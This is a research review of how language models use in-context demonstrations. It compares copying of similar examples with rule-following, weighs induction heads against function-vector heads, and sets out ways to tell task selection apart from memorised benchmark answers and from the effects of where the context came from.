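
For example, if the copied form has a probability of 0.12 and the rule-following form 0.03, P(copy) is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.03) = 0.8. Yang and colleagues count a model as copying when P(copy) is 0.70 or above and as following the rule when it is 0.30 or below.

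| | Models | P(copy) | Rule-following form ranks first of four | Model writes it unprompted by choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy** | Five Pythia models (410M to 12B), Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.73–0.91 | 1–12% | 0–5% |
| **In between** | OLMo-2-1B, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.49–0.58 | 11–34% | 1–6% |
| **Follow the rule** | OLMo-2-7B and 13B, Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, Gemma-3-4B | 0.00–0.21 | 69–100% | 30–93% |

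The third column shows how often the right combination of endings ranks first among all four, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The copying models score lower than that, which a lack of ability wouldn't explain. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model copies, since Pythia-12B copies while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, follows the rule.

P(copy) covers only the two candidate answers. OLMo-2-7B has a P(copy) of 0.21, but it wrote the rule-following form on only 30 per cent of prompts and stopped after one ending on 63 per cent. The experimenters also chose what counts as "closest". *Vok-il-nak* shares "many" with the query, just as *zud-or-um* shares "big". When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with real noun endings from Southern Quechua, models did not consistently prefer one kind of copy to the other. In that version, they seem to favour any combination the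 prompt has already shown.

### Which words control the answer

Yang and colleagues ran the deletion test on eight of the models. With the full prompt, Pythia-2.8B favoured the copied form by odds of about 7 to 1. After they deleted the closest example, it favoured the rule-following form by about 4 to 1, whereas deleting two unrelated lines changed the odds by only about 5 per cent. So Pythia-2.8B had enough information to prefer the rule-following form, but the closest example overrode that preference. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the closest example made less difference than deleting unrelated lines.

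In the five rule-following models tested, removing unrelated lines as a control still lowered the log odds of the right form by 0.44 to 0.89. An experimenter should therefore set a margin for the control in advance instead of expecting no change.

Deletion also shortens the prompt and shifts everything after the gap. Attention blocking avoids this by leaving the text in place and, at the position where the model answers, stopping it from attending to chosen words. Yang and colleagues blocked either the closest example's ending (*-um*) or the word in the query that calls for a different ending ("many"). Blocking *-um* made Pythia-2.8B switch from copying to following the rule. Blocking "many" had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, moving its odds from about 7,000 to 1 in favour of the right form to about 4.5 to 1 against it.

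Such measurements can depend on numerical precision. When Yang and colleagues ran Pythia-12B, the gap between the two blocking effects was 3.7 in a common 16-bit number format and 1.9 in 32-bit arithmetic. The sign was the same in both, but comparisons of effect size across models should use 32-bit arithmetic.

### The query gains control before the answers improve

OLMo-2-7B's developers have published copies of the model saved during training, so Yang and colleagues could follow the change. They subtracted the size of the effect of blocking "many" from the size of the effect of blocking *-um*:

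$$D=|\Delta_{\text{closest ending}}|-|\Delta_{\text{requested value}}|$$

Each Δ is the change in the log odds between the two candidates. A positive *D* means the closest example has more control over the answer, and a negative *D* means the query does.

For OLMo-2-7B, *D* turned negative somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens. The model could already copy the noun and recover each ending separately. But the right form didn't rank first on more than 25 per cent of prompts until about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a second set of items, and the model didn't write it on at least 15 per cent of prompts until about 3.6 trillion. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy at 700 billion tokens would have classed the model as a copier, although its answers already depended more on the query.

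The order doesn't hold in every training run. Two other runs, OLMo-3-7B and Comma, met every criterion Yang and colleagues set for it, but an older OLMo run changed sign repeatedly and settled only after its accuracy had begun to rise. When the task used short codes instead of word endings, the two changes in OLMo-2-7B came at about the same time. A weaker result held across all 17 training runs: no model that ended below chance had made a lasting switch to the query.

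### Are induction heads responsible?

Yang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia-2.8B at the answer position with outputs from other prompts. Given the correct first ending, the model then picked the correct second one 49 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent, so these heads do contribute to the copying. But the model still wrote the whole missing form on only 11 per cent of prompts, up from 5 per cent, since stopping a model from copying doesn't give it another way to find the answer.

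Induction heads may matter much less on ordinary tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the demonstrated task. Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. They put ten demonstrations in each prompt and disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average.

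Disabling the top induction heads lowered accuracy, but some of those heads also scored highly as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the overlapping heads intact, disabling the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads in models with more than 1 billion weights. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy severely even when the top induction heads were left intact.

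Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, though they described their evidence for large models as correlational. They also measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of their models.

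Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. One task was to tell letter strings such as "X H X H" from random ones, with "Foo" and "Bar" as labels. With ten demonstrations, Llama-3-8B scored 91.3 per cent. Disabling 1 per cent of its attention heads, chosen for induction, lowered the score to 59.7 per cent, while disabling random heads in the same layers lowered it only to 85.9 per cent. Blocking only the induction heads' attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one lowered it to 65.3 per cent.

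Crosbie and Shutova ablated induction heads without excluding those that are also function-vector heads, so this overlap could explain part of their result. Their tasks also differ from Yin and Steinhardt's, and induction heads seem well suited to recognising repeated patterns of letters. Running Crosbie and Shutova's tasks with Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion would show which difference matters more.

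Neither study can replace conflict items. Researchers identify induction heads by what they do on repeated random strings, but as the month-and-colour example shows, the same head may also match categories. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, so some of them might still copy by similarity. Yin and Steinhardt's result counts against literal copying as the main source of accuracy on ordinary tasks in the larger models they tested, but it doesn't rule out copying by similarity.

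### What each outcome supports

| Result on conflict items | Counts against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copied answer, and deleting the similar demonstration removes the pull | Selection or learning as the source of these answers | Whether the model can do the task when no similar demonstration interferes |
| Copied answer, and the pull survives the deletion | Copying from that demonstration | Copying from another one, or a preference for that word |
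| Rule-following answer on a familiar task, such as sentiment | Copying the nearest demonstration | Selection, learning and memorised answers |
| Rule-following answer from definitions made up for the prompt | Copying the nearest demonstration, memorised answers and selection of a stored mapping | Selection of a general task, "combine the definitions" |

The last row describes the eight rule-following models in the wug test. A stored mapping is an implausible explanation here, as it is when label words are drawn at random, because Yang and colleagues' list of 30 endings allows 657,720 ways to assign four different endings to the same four words.

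Copying in pieces is harder to exclude. A model could take *-or* from the "big" lines and *-nak* from the "many" lines, using something like an induction head for each, and join them. This takes more than repeating the nearest demonstration, since the model has to find the two pieces in different places and put them in order, but it needs very little learning.

"Combine the definitions" could also be a training task in the sense used here. If the definitions count as part of the input, joining the endings they specify is a fixed operation, like looking up a word in a glossary. Two of Yang and colleagues' other results fit this reading. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-2-7B ranked the right form first on at least 45 per cent of prompts in every rewording except one, which removed the definitions and left only the combined forms. The endings can still be worked out from those forms, so a model that learns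 from demonstrations should still have been able to do the task.

The other result comes from further training, in which Yang and colleagues replaced 3 per cent of the training text of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, with definitions of endings followed by requests for combinations. None of the words or endings in these documents appeared in the test. Within 50 million tokens, P(copy) fell from 0.82 to almost zero, and the model wrote the missing form on 56 per cent of prompts. Five larger models trained on documents of this kind showed no overall gain on other tests of composition. One would expect this if the documents had taught the models a specific operation, which the prompts then selected.

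Experimenters could test this reading by also making the joining rule unpredictable. For each prompt, they would draw a rule from a large set, such as reversing the letters of one ending or inserting a particular vowel between the two, and reveal it only through the demonstrations. A model that uses one fixed joining rule can score no higher than the best single rule would across the prompts. If the model reliably beats that score on conflict items, "combine the definitions" no longer explains its answers.

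## Telling task selection from memorised answers

A model may avoid copying on a conflict item simply because it has memorised the answer. This is a serious possibility for sentiment labelling, since the reviews in well-known benchmarks have been on the web with their labels for years.

Demonstrations can make a model more likely to recall memorised answers. Suppose the query is a film review from a public benchmark whose file was in the training data. The review may also have appeared in a newspaper or on a fan site, so without demonstrations it could be followed by many things besides a label. If 16 other items from the benchmark come before it in the same format, the benchmark file becomes the most probable source of the text, and the label in that file becomes the most probable next word. Accuracy rises even though the model hasn't applied any rule about sentiment.

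Recalling memorised answers is easy to mistake for task selection because the demonstrations are only a cue in both cases. A few may therefore be enough, and wrong labels may do little harm, as in Min and colleagues' experiments. New items can help tell the two apart, because only a stored rule would help the model answer them.

### How demonstrations bring memorised text to the surface

Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-4 on 200 training items from each of four datasets. The datasets were WNLI and RTE, which test textual entailment; TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they need; and DBpedia.

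To detect memorised items, they split each item in two, gave GPT-4 the first part and asked for the rest. The first part usually had 60 to 80 per cent of the words, though in WNLI it was the first sentence of the pair. They counted an item as memorised if GPT-4 judged that the completion matched the original exactly or nearly. Human checkers changed 5 per cent of these judgements.

The prompt also contained 0, 25, 50, 100 or 200 other items from the same dataset, with both parts shown. Without these extra items, GPT-4 reproduced 11 to 16.5 per cent of the items, depending on the dataset. It reproduced 18 to 63.5 per cent with 25 or 50 (the few-shot condition), and it reproduced 24 to 75 per cent with 100 or 200 (many-shot). WNLI had the highest figure and RTE the lowest.

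Golchin and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt. Naming the dataset made almost no difference once there were 25 demonstrations. Removing the labels also made little difference, except on WNLI, where recall fell by 22.5 points with 200 demonstrations. So recall depended mostly on the text of the demonstrations.

Golchin and colleagues also measured GPT-4's ordinary accuracy on the same items with the same numbers of demonstrations. With labels in the prompt, accuracy and recall correlated at 1.00 for WNLI, 0.91 for TREC and 0.88 for DBpedia. For RTE the correlation was −0.30, because accuracy fell as demonstrations were added. They conclude that demonstrations help when recall reaches about 40 per cent, and they attribute the whole improvement on WNLI to memorisation.

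### Why the correlation doesn't establish recall of answers

Each correlation is calculated from only five prompt sizes. In an invented example, a model given 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations reproduces 15, 40, 41, 42 and 43 per cent of the items, and labels 70, 85, 86, 86 and 87 per cent correctly. The correlation between the two percentages is above 0.99, but almost all of it comes from the jump between 0 and 25 demonstrations. A model that selected the task after a few demonstrations, and completed the texts better once it knew the format, could produce these numbers without recalling any labels.

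The completion test does not require the model to produce a label. As Li and Flanigan (2023) point out in *Task Contamination*, a model may have seen an input without its label. This is especially likely for DBpedia, whose descriptions come from Wikipedia articles.

GPT-4 may not have needed to remember the WNLI text. In one example, the first sentence is "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful" and the second is "Pete is very successful". The second repeats a clause of the first with a name in place of the pronoun, and a capable model could learn this pattern from 25 examples. The label would help it choose the name, which might explain part of the 22.5-point drop. Running the same test on newly written pairs would show how much of the 75 per cent is recall.

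Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) had a similar problem in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* when they asked the model Qwen3.8-27B to guess a hidden word in each benchmark item. It guessed correctly on 43 to 70 per cent of sentence pairs, mostly because the word also appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, it guessed correctly on 23 to 35 per cent.

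Golchin and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more accurate on the items it reproduced than on the others. But this gap was already present without demonstrations, and the reproduced items may be easier. The researchers also chose the datasets because GPT-4 appeared to have seen them, so they had no unseen items for comparison.

It is also unsettled whether demonstrations generally help recall. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that examples from the same dataset usually raise a model's confidence in unseen text but lower it for memorised text. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) put retrieved documents before 50,000 web passages and measured the probability of each passage's true continuation. The added context suppressed recall more often than it enabled it, mainly for passages near the threshold they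 used. This result doesn't contradict Golchin and colleagues, because the retrieved documents came from other collections, but the 2025 result is hard to reconcile with Golchin and colleagues' findings.

### Datasets too recent to memorise

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the model-dataset pairs, the dataset was released before the model's training data was collected, and in the other 56 it was released afterwards. On the older datasets, the models far more often beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. Li and Flanigan then excluded the newer pairs in which the model could generate examples of the task on request. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the remaining 51 newer pairs, with or without demonstrations.

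Better results on older datasets count against the view that these models learned new tasks from a few examples, but they aren't specific evidence of stored answers. Li and Flanigan use "task contamination" to mean that the training data contained examples of the task. Having such examples is also what makes a task a training task, so task selection predicts the same result.

Some of the newer datasets had fairly familiar tasks, such as judging sentiment in political news. A model that selects known tasks should succeed on these, unless the change of topic makes the task new. However, the open models scored close to the baseline even on older datasets, so many of the failures on newer ones may be due to weak models.

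Dates are also an imperfect guide to exposure. Researchers tried one newer dataset on GPT-3 models before releasing it, which may have put the items into OpenAI's later training data. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) argues that comparing models by training date is also flawed because newer models are both more capable and more exposed.

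In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both seen and unseen data. They gave each model prompts with 20 demonstrations from five popular data tables, such as the Titanic passenger list, and from five tables that were not freely available before 2022. They altered irrelevant digits, renamed columns and rounded numbers. These changes lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points on the memorised tables and made no significant difference on the new ones.

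Half of GPT-4's drop in accuracy came from the Titanic table, where it fell from 96 to 80 per cent. This is good evidence that memorised answers had raised the original score. On a new income table built to resemble a popular older one, GPT-4 scored 78 per cent before the changes and 77 per cent after, so it evidently didn't need memorised rows there. When Bordt and colleagues replaced the column names with codes and standardised the numbers, its accuracy fell to 57 per cent, so it had relied on knowing what the columns meant. Every test in this comparison used 20 demonstrations, so the results can't show how much the demonstrations helped on seen and unseen rows.

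### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. In one, the model had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where 25 + 17 is 43 instead of 42. They also checked whether the model understood the change, for example by asking which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, but it did substantially worse than on the originals. Giving it up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on the addition task but did not close it.

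A drop in accuracy on base 9 sums can't distinguish memorised answers from task selection, because a model that has memorised "25 + 17 = 42" will make the same mistake as one that has selected ordinary addition. Longer numbers are more informative. A model could conceivably store the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly with extra digits in base 10 than in other bases, which they read as memorisation. At that length, a well-practised procedure for base 10 seems likelier.

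GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Task selection predicts this if the common bases have higher priors, but so does any theory in which practice improves a skill. Wu and colleagues also couldn't be sure that the altered tasks were as hard as the originals, because base 11 needs an extra digit.

### Deciding what the model has seen

Li and Flanigan, like Bordt and colleagues, had to infer what the models had seen, but some researchers now control it. *Hubble* (2025) describes models whose developers inserted benchmark items into the pretraining text. The models began to memorise an item after as little as one copy, but with small exceptions they did no better on other items from the same benchmark. On WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, they did worse on inserted items presented in a new format than on unseen items.

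For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible values, only one of them right. The right value depended on an arbitrary association that a model could know only from training. Singh trained one add-on set of weights on half the associations and another on the other half, so exactly one of the two versions of the model had seen any given task. Having seen a task raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from about the chance level of 25 per cent. The tasks were the same in both conditions, so their difficulty can't explain the difference.

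### Five controls and what they miss

**Items written after the training cutoff** are the most direct way to keep a model from answering from memory. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 sentence pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, excluded sentences that shared a 13-word sequence with an open training corpus, and kept only pairs whose labels human volunteers confirmed. New items can still contain old shortcuts, such as a negation that signals a contradiction. When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy if the new items imitated an older benchmark's style. Success on new items therefore shows that a model did not recall those items, but it may still have relied on such shortcuts.

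When new text is scarce, experimenters can regenerate items from a template by drawing new names or numbers. The new values should change the correct answer, so that a stored answer becomes wrong. Bordt and colleagues altered digits without changing the answers, so a model that still recognised the row could have scored well. Templates also don't rule out stored knowledge of the underlying problem. In Singh's experiment, exposure still gave a benefit of 2.8 to 5.6 points after the database schema or programming interface changed.

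Paraphrases change the wording but keep the answer, so a model that depends on the exact string should do worse on them. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), they don't remove more diffuse memorisation, which can only be ruled out with genuinely new items. The evidence on paraphrasing is mixed. It barely reduced Singh's effect, but a *Hubble* model trained on paraphrased questions from the benchmark MMLU failed on the originals. Each of Singh's tasks had a unique key, which may have made the tasks easier to recognise in new wording. A paraphrase can also be less clear than the original, so experimenters should paraphrase unseen items too and subtract any drop in performance on those from the drop on the items being tested.

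Searching the training corpus for test items is possible only where the corpus is open, and *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that such a search misses paraphrased items. A search can also match an item's source text without finding the item itself. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found 72 per cent of the premises in the first round of ANLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, but only 1 to 4 per cent of the long hypotheses paired with premises in ANLI and a similar benchmark, MNLI. The corpus evidently contained much of the source text but few of the benchmark items. Performance on items with a matching premise was no more robust to altered wording than performance on the rest.

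A completion test for verbatim recall works best on details that nobody could guess. Bordt and colleagues asked for names or measurements with many decimal places, which are much harder to reconstruct than a WNLI sentence. Success is strong evidence that the model has seen the row, but doesn't show that it knows the label. Failure is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the row, because a prompt may not elicit everything a model has stored.

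### Comparing the benefit on seen and unseen items

The decisive test compares a model's performance on a familiar task with and without demonstrations, using items it saw in training and a matched set it didn't. Demonstrations should improve performance equally on both sets if the model is selecting a task, but only on the seen items if it is recalling memorised answers. Experimenters who can't randomly assign which items the model sees in training should at least match the sets by removing duplicates and drawing both from the same distribution, as *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) does. That study also balances the labels in the context so that a model can't succeed by favouring the most common one.

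"The same gain" needs some care, because a model that recalls answers without any demonstrations has less room to improve on seen items. A better measure is the share of errors that demonstrations remove:

$$\frac{\text{error rate without demonstrations}-\text{error rate with demonstrations}}{\text{error rate without demonstrations}}$$

Here are three cases with invented accuracies:

| What the model does | Seen items, without and with demonstrations | Unseen items, without and with demonstrations | Share of errors removed, seen and unseen |
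|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the task and recalls nothing | 60% → 85% | 60% → 85% | 62.5% and 62.5% |
| Recalls answers when demonstrations provide the cue | 60% → 85% | 60% → 60% | 62.5% and 0% |
| Selects the task, and recalls half the seen answers with any prompt | 80% → 92.5% | 60% → 85% | 62.5% and 62.5% |

In the third case, demonstrations remove the same share of errors on seen and unseen items. Recall leaves only half the original errors on seen items, so the gain is 12.5 points there and 25 on unseen items. Comparing only the point gains would make this look like a failure of selection.

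A model may both select a known task and recall memorised answers. Demonstrations would then improve its accuracy somewhat on unseen items and more on seen items. The gain on unseen items can't come from memorised answers, but it could come from selecting the task, learning it from the demonstrations, or learning the output format. To prevent gains from learning the format, the prompt without demonstrations should list the permitted labels, and the experimenters should score the model by which of those labels it assigns the highest probability.

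## Changing where the context comes from

A higher score with demonstrations than without them doesn't show which part of the demonstrations helped. They add length, a format, typical inputs, label words and the pairing of inputs with labels, all in the style of whoever wrote them. If the model uses the context only to select a task, two contexts that give the same evidence about the task should lead to the same answers, whoever wrote them.

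Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two contexts *C*₁ and *C*₂,

$$p(C_1\mid t)=k\,p(C_2\mid t)\ \text{ for every candidate task } t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(t\mid C_1)=p(t\mid C_2)$$

Two contexts that are equally probable under every task satisfy this with *k* = 1, but any constant works, because rescaling the posterior probabilities to add up to 1 cancels it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of human-written demonstrations has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under sentiment labelling and 10⁻⁴² under topic labelling. A language model writes a second set in more predictable prose, with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under sentiment labelling and 10⁻³² under topic labelling. The second set is ten billion times more probable under either task, but each set is 100 times more probable under sentiment labelling than under topic labelling, so both should produce the same answers.

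Equal posteriors over tasks imply equal answers only if, once the task is fixed, the answer depends on the query alone. Copying from the demonstrations would violate this assumption, so the demonstrations in the two contexts should also be equally similar to the query.

Two contexts can have the same probability under a language model while favouring different tasks, because that probability is an average over tasks. To check that two contexts give the same evidence, an experimenter could put many clear demonstrations of one candidate task before each context, record the probability the model then gives that context, and repeat this for every task on the list. This estimates each context's probability under each task, provided that the opening demonstrations settle the task.

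### When the source is itself evidence

A defender of task selection can explain almost any difference between sources by saying that the source is evidence about the task. That may well be true. A context with a recognisable source has the probability

$$p(C\mid t)=p(\text{source}\mid t)\;p(\text{text}\mid \text{source},t)$$

and the first factor can differ between tasks. Imagine that machine-written reviews are five times as common in documents that label topics as in documents that label sentiment. A machine-written style then divides the odds for sentiment labelling by five. If each of eight demonstrations counts as separate evidence of this kind, it divides them by 5⁸, or about 390,000.

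Researchers therefore have to specify before the test whether the source of the context is evidence about the task, which tasks it favours, and whether it counts once or once per demonstration.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, offer a way to put a number on trust in a source. They treat a description of a task as a prior that has some probability *p* of being about the right task, which they call its reliability:

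$$\text{prior over tasks}=p\,Q_{\text{desc}}+(1-p)\,Q_0$$

*Q*<sub>desc</sub> is the distribution of tasks that the description suggests, and *Q*₀ is the distribution without a description. In their linear regression with five coefficients, a very precise description that is certain to be relevant helps an ideal predictor that has seen no demonstrations as much as about 106 demonstrations would. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the description is of some other task, it helps only as much as 4.7 demonstrations.

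Small transformers learned from their training data how much weight to give descriptions. When 90 per cent of the training descriptions were relevant, they gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, even in tests where all of them were relevant. So the same words can reasonably have different effects when they come from different sources. Such a difference refutes task selection only if its defender has ruled it out.

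### What each control holds fixed

The following controls replace ordinary demonstrations of the target task. Every prompt should list the permitted labels, as in the comparison of seen and unseen items.

| Context | What it shares with the demonstrations | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | The query and the list of labels | Everything else |
| Scrambled text | Length | Meaning and format |
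| Another task's demonstrations | Length, format and the presence of some task | Inputs, label words and rule |
| Unlabelled target inputs | Inputs | No labels, so no pairs |
| Model-written demonstrations | Task, label words and format | Author, and whatever differs with the author |
| Instructions | Task | Description instead of examples |

**Scrambled text** is a poor control if it is just the demonstrations' words shuffled, because "soup", "waiter" and "Negative" suggest labelling restaurant reviews whatever order they come in. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, used three better substitutes for an instruction: a string of tokens, each about as probable as the instruction's token at the same position; a passage of encyclopedia text with roughly the same length and probability as the instruction;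 and an instruction for a different task. They point out that only the last of these still indicates to the model that there is a task.

**Another task's demonstrations** may also help the model infer which tasks are likely. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a small transformer on prompts that began with 50 examples from each of 20 other regression tasks. The coefficients of all the tasks in a prompt varied around the same average, which could be estimated from the earlier tasks. The transformer used those tasks almost as well as a Bayesian method that knew how the prompts had been generated. A language model might learn something similar from worksheets that contain several related exercises, so experimenters should use several unrelated tasks and report the result for each.

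Using **unlabelled inputs** changes the layout of the context as well as the information in it. Min and colleagues found that keeping the layout of input-label pairs preserved much of the benefit of demonstrations, even when only the inputs or only the labels were genuine. Golchin and colleagues found that unlabelled items can help a model recall a benchmark, which is another reason to use unpublished queries.

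**Model-written demonstrations** often differ from human-written ones in quality. *Self-Evolving GPT* (2024) lists incorrect formatting, noise and low diversity among their faults. *Self-ICL* (2023) considers four aspects when constructing demonstrations: the pairing of input and label, the range of inputs, the set of labels, and the format. An experimenter can fix the format with a program and have the same people check all the labels, but matching the variety of the inputs is harder.

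A simpler test varies only the stated source. The experimenter keeps the demonstrations identical and adds a sentence saying that either customers or a language model wrote them. If the defender has declared that authorship is not evidence, the model should give the same answers to both prompts, within a preset margin. However, this tests the effect of a claim about authorship, and a model may respond differently to an author's actual style.

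### Weighing an instruction against demonstrations

Instructions and demonstrations can provide the same amount of evidence about a task, even though their wording can hardly ever match. Nguyen and colleagues measure a description by its effective sample size, the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce a model's error as much as the description does.

To test language models, they drew a hidden average, listed a few numbers scattered around it with a standard deviation of 60, and asked for the next number. Some prompts also described the hidden average, for example as coming from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. Precision is one over the variance, so this description is as precise as 60²/10² = 36 of the listed numbers. If four numbers average 550, the best estimate is

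$$\frac{36\times510+4\times550}{40}=514$$

The ideal predictor's effective sample size was 34.6. None of the five models tested with reasoning disabled reached a third of that. Four of the six models tested with reasoning enabled, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, had errors close to the ideal predictor's. They also responded appropriately when the prompt gave a wider standard deviation for the same descriptions.

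Nguyen and colleagues then stated that the description had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and made it wrong at that rate. This reduced the ideal predictor's effective sample size to 5.0. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched that value with reasoning but reached only about 1 without it.

The results without reasoning contradict the claim that these models respond equally to equal evidence, whether it comes from instructions or demonstrations. But they may only mean that the models can't calculate a weighted average without intermediate steps. A hypothesis about task selection should therefore specify whether reasoning is enabled. It also needs support from other tasks, because estimating a hidden number is very different from choosing between sentiment labelling and translation.

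### Dividing up a gain of 22 points

In this invented example, demonstrations raise a model's accuracy from 52 to 74 per cent. The experimenters try three other contexts and arrange the results in order:

| Context | Accuracy | Gain over the row above | Possible explanation of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | | |
| Another task's demonstrations | 58% | 6 points | Format, length and the presence of a task |
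| Unlabelled target inputs | 66% | 8 points | The kind of input |
| Target inputs with shuffled labels | 68% | 2 points | Label words and the layout of pairs |
| Correct pairs | 74% | 6 points | The pairing of inputs with labels |

The gains add up to 22 points, and 16 of them don't depend on correct pairing. The unlabelled prompt both introduces target inputs and removes the labels used in the prompt above it, so the gains don't establish that the inputs contributed 8 points and the label words only 2. If losing the layout of pairs lowered the score by 4 points, the inputs must have contributed 12.

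Even with the layout fixed, the contributions can depend on the order in which the experimenters add the parts. A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination. Suppose every prompt now contains complete pairs, with the inputs and the label words each taken from either the target task or the other task. The labels are in random order throughout, and the invented accuracies are:

| | Other task's label words | Target task's label words |
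|---|---|---|
| **Other task's inputs** | 58% | 65% |
| **Target task's inputs** | 66% | 68% |

Changing the inputs first attributes 8 points to them and 2 to the label words, while changing the label words first attributes 7 points to them and 3 to the inputs. Neither order is the right one, so the study should report the averages over both, which are 5.5 points for the inputs and 4.5 for the label words. The two changes together add 10 points, 5 fewer than the sum of their separate effects, and the study should report this interaction too.

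Task selection would produce interactions like this even if the inputs and the label words were independent evidence. Suppose the right task has a prior of 0.1 and each cue multiplies its odds by 20. One cue raises the posterior to 0.69 and both raise it to 0.98, so the second cue adds much less than the first. With a prior of 0.001, one cue raises the posterior only to 0.02 and both raise it to 0.29, so the second adds much more. This happens because independent evidence is additive in log odds, and accuracy generally isn't linear in log odds.

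Correct pairing doesn't fit in the two-by-two table, because labels can be correct only when the inputs and label words both belong to the target task. The 6 points from correct pairing come from a separate comparison with shuffled labels. The model may have learned from the pairs or used them as further evidence for a known task, and a breakdown of the gain can't show which happened. Repeating the comparison with new label words, such as "lamp" and "river", would be more informative.

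### Problems without solutions

Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, tried two substitutes for human-written demonstrations in prompts that could contain hundreds of examples. One was a set of model-written solutions that reached the right final answer, and the other was a set of problems without solutions. Both worked well on difficult reasoning tasks.

The success of model-written solutions is consistent with source invariance but doesn't test it cleanly, because filtering by the final answer favours problems the model can already solve, and a model's solutions may be more explicit than a textbook's. A controlled comparison would use model and textbook solutions to the same problems, with the same number of steps.

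The unlabelled problems are better evidence that a context can help without supplying the answers. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) suggests that relevant problems may cue skills the model already has, and that the model strictly needs answers only for a truly new task. But it adds that unlabelled examples might work even for an unseen task if the training data narrowed the possible tasks enough.

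Later work shows that unlabelled inputs can also help a model learn. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, combined a few labelled examples with a block of unlabelled inputs and got better predictions than with the labelled examples alone. For instance, the inputs can reveal that the data fall into two groups, which the labels then identify. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that a one-layer model can't use unlabelled data in this way.

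An experimenter can separate this kind of learning from cueing by using arbitrary label words. Without labelled reviews, unlabelled ones can't show whether "lamp" means favourable or unfavourable, so accuracy should stay at chance under either explanation. With two labelled reviews, extra unlabelled ones might help the model find the boundary between the groups. If unlabelled reviews help as much when the labels are familiar and no reviews are labelled, the model is probably using a task it had already learned.

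The gains Agarwal and colleagues found may not carry over to stronger models. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that increasing the demonstrations from few to many did not improve performance on mathematics and science questions, presumably because the model already knew enough from pretraining. Large prompts also led to more format errors. A null result on such questions is weak evidence about whether the source of the context matters, because no context could help much.

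### Moving the effect of a context to another prompt

If a context identifies a task, the network must carry that information to the position where it answers. Experimenters can try to extract the information and insert it into a prompt without demonstrations.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson did this with 18 simple tasks and models of up to 30 billion weights in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). In one example, the demonstrations pair "Apple" with "Red" and "Lime" with "Green", and the last line is "Plum →". The experimenters record the model's internal representation of the final arrow at a middle layer, which they call a task vector. They then give the model only "Corn →" and replace the arrow's representation at the same layer with the vector. If this works, the model answers "Yellow". The vector can't contain that answer because the first prompt used "Plum" instead of "Corn".

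With a transplanted vector, the model kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy it had with ordinary prompting. With no vector, it scored 10 to 20 per cent on the same queries. Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77 and 78 per cent of the time.

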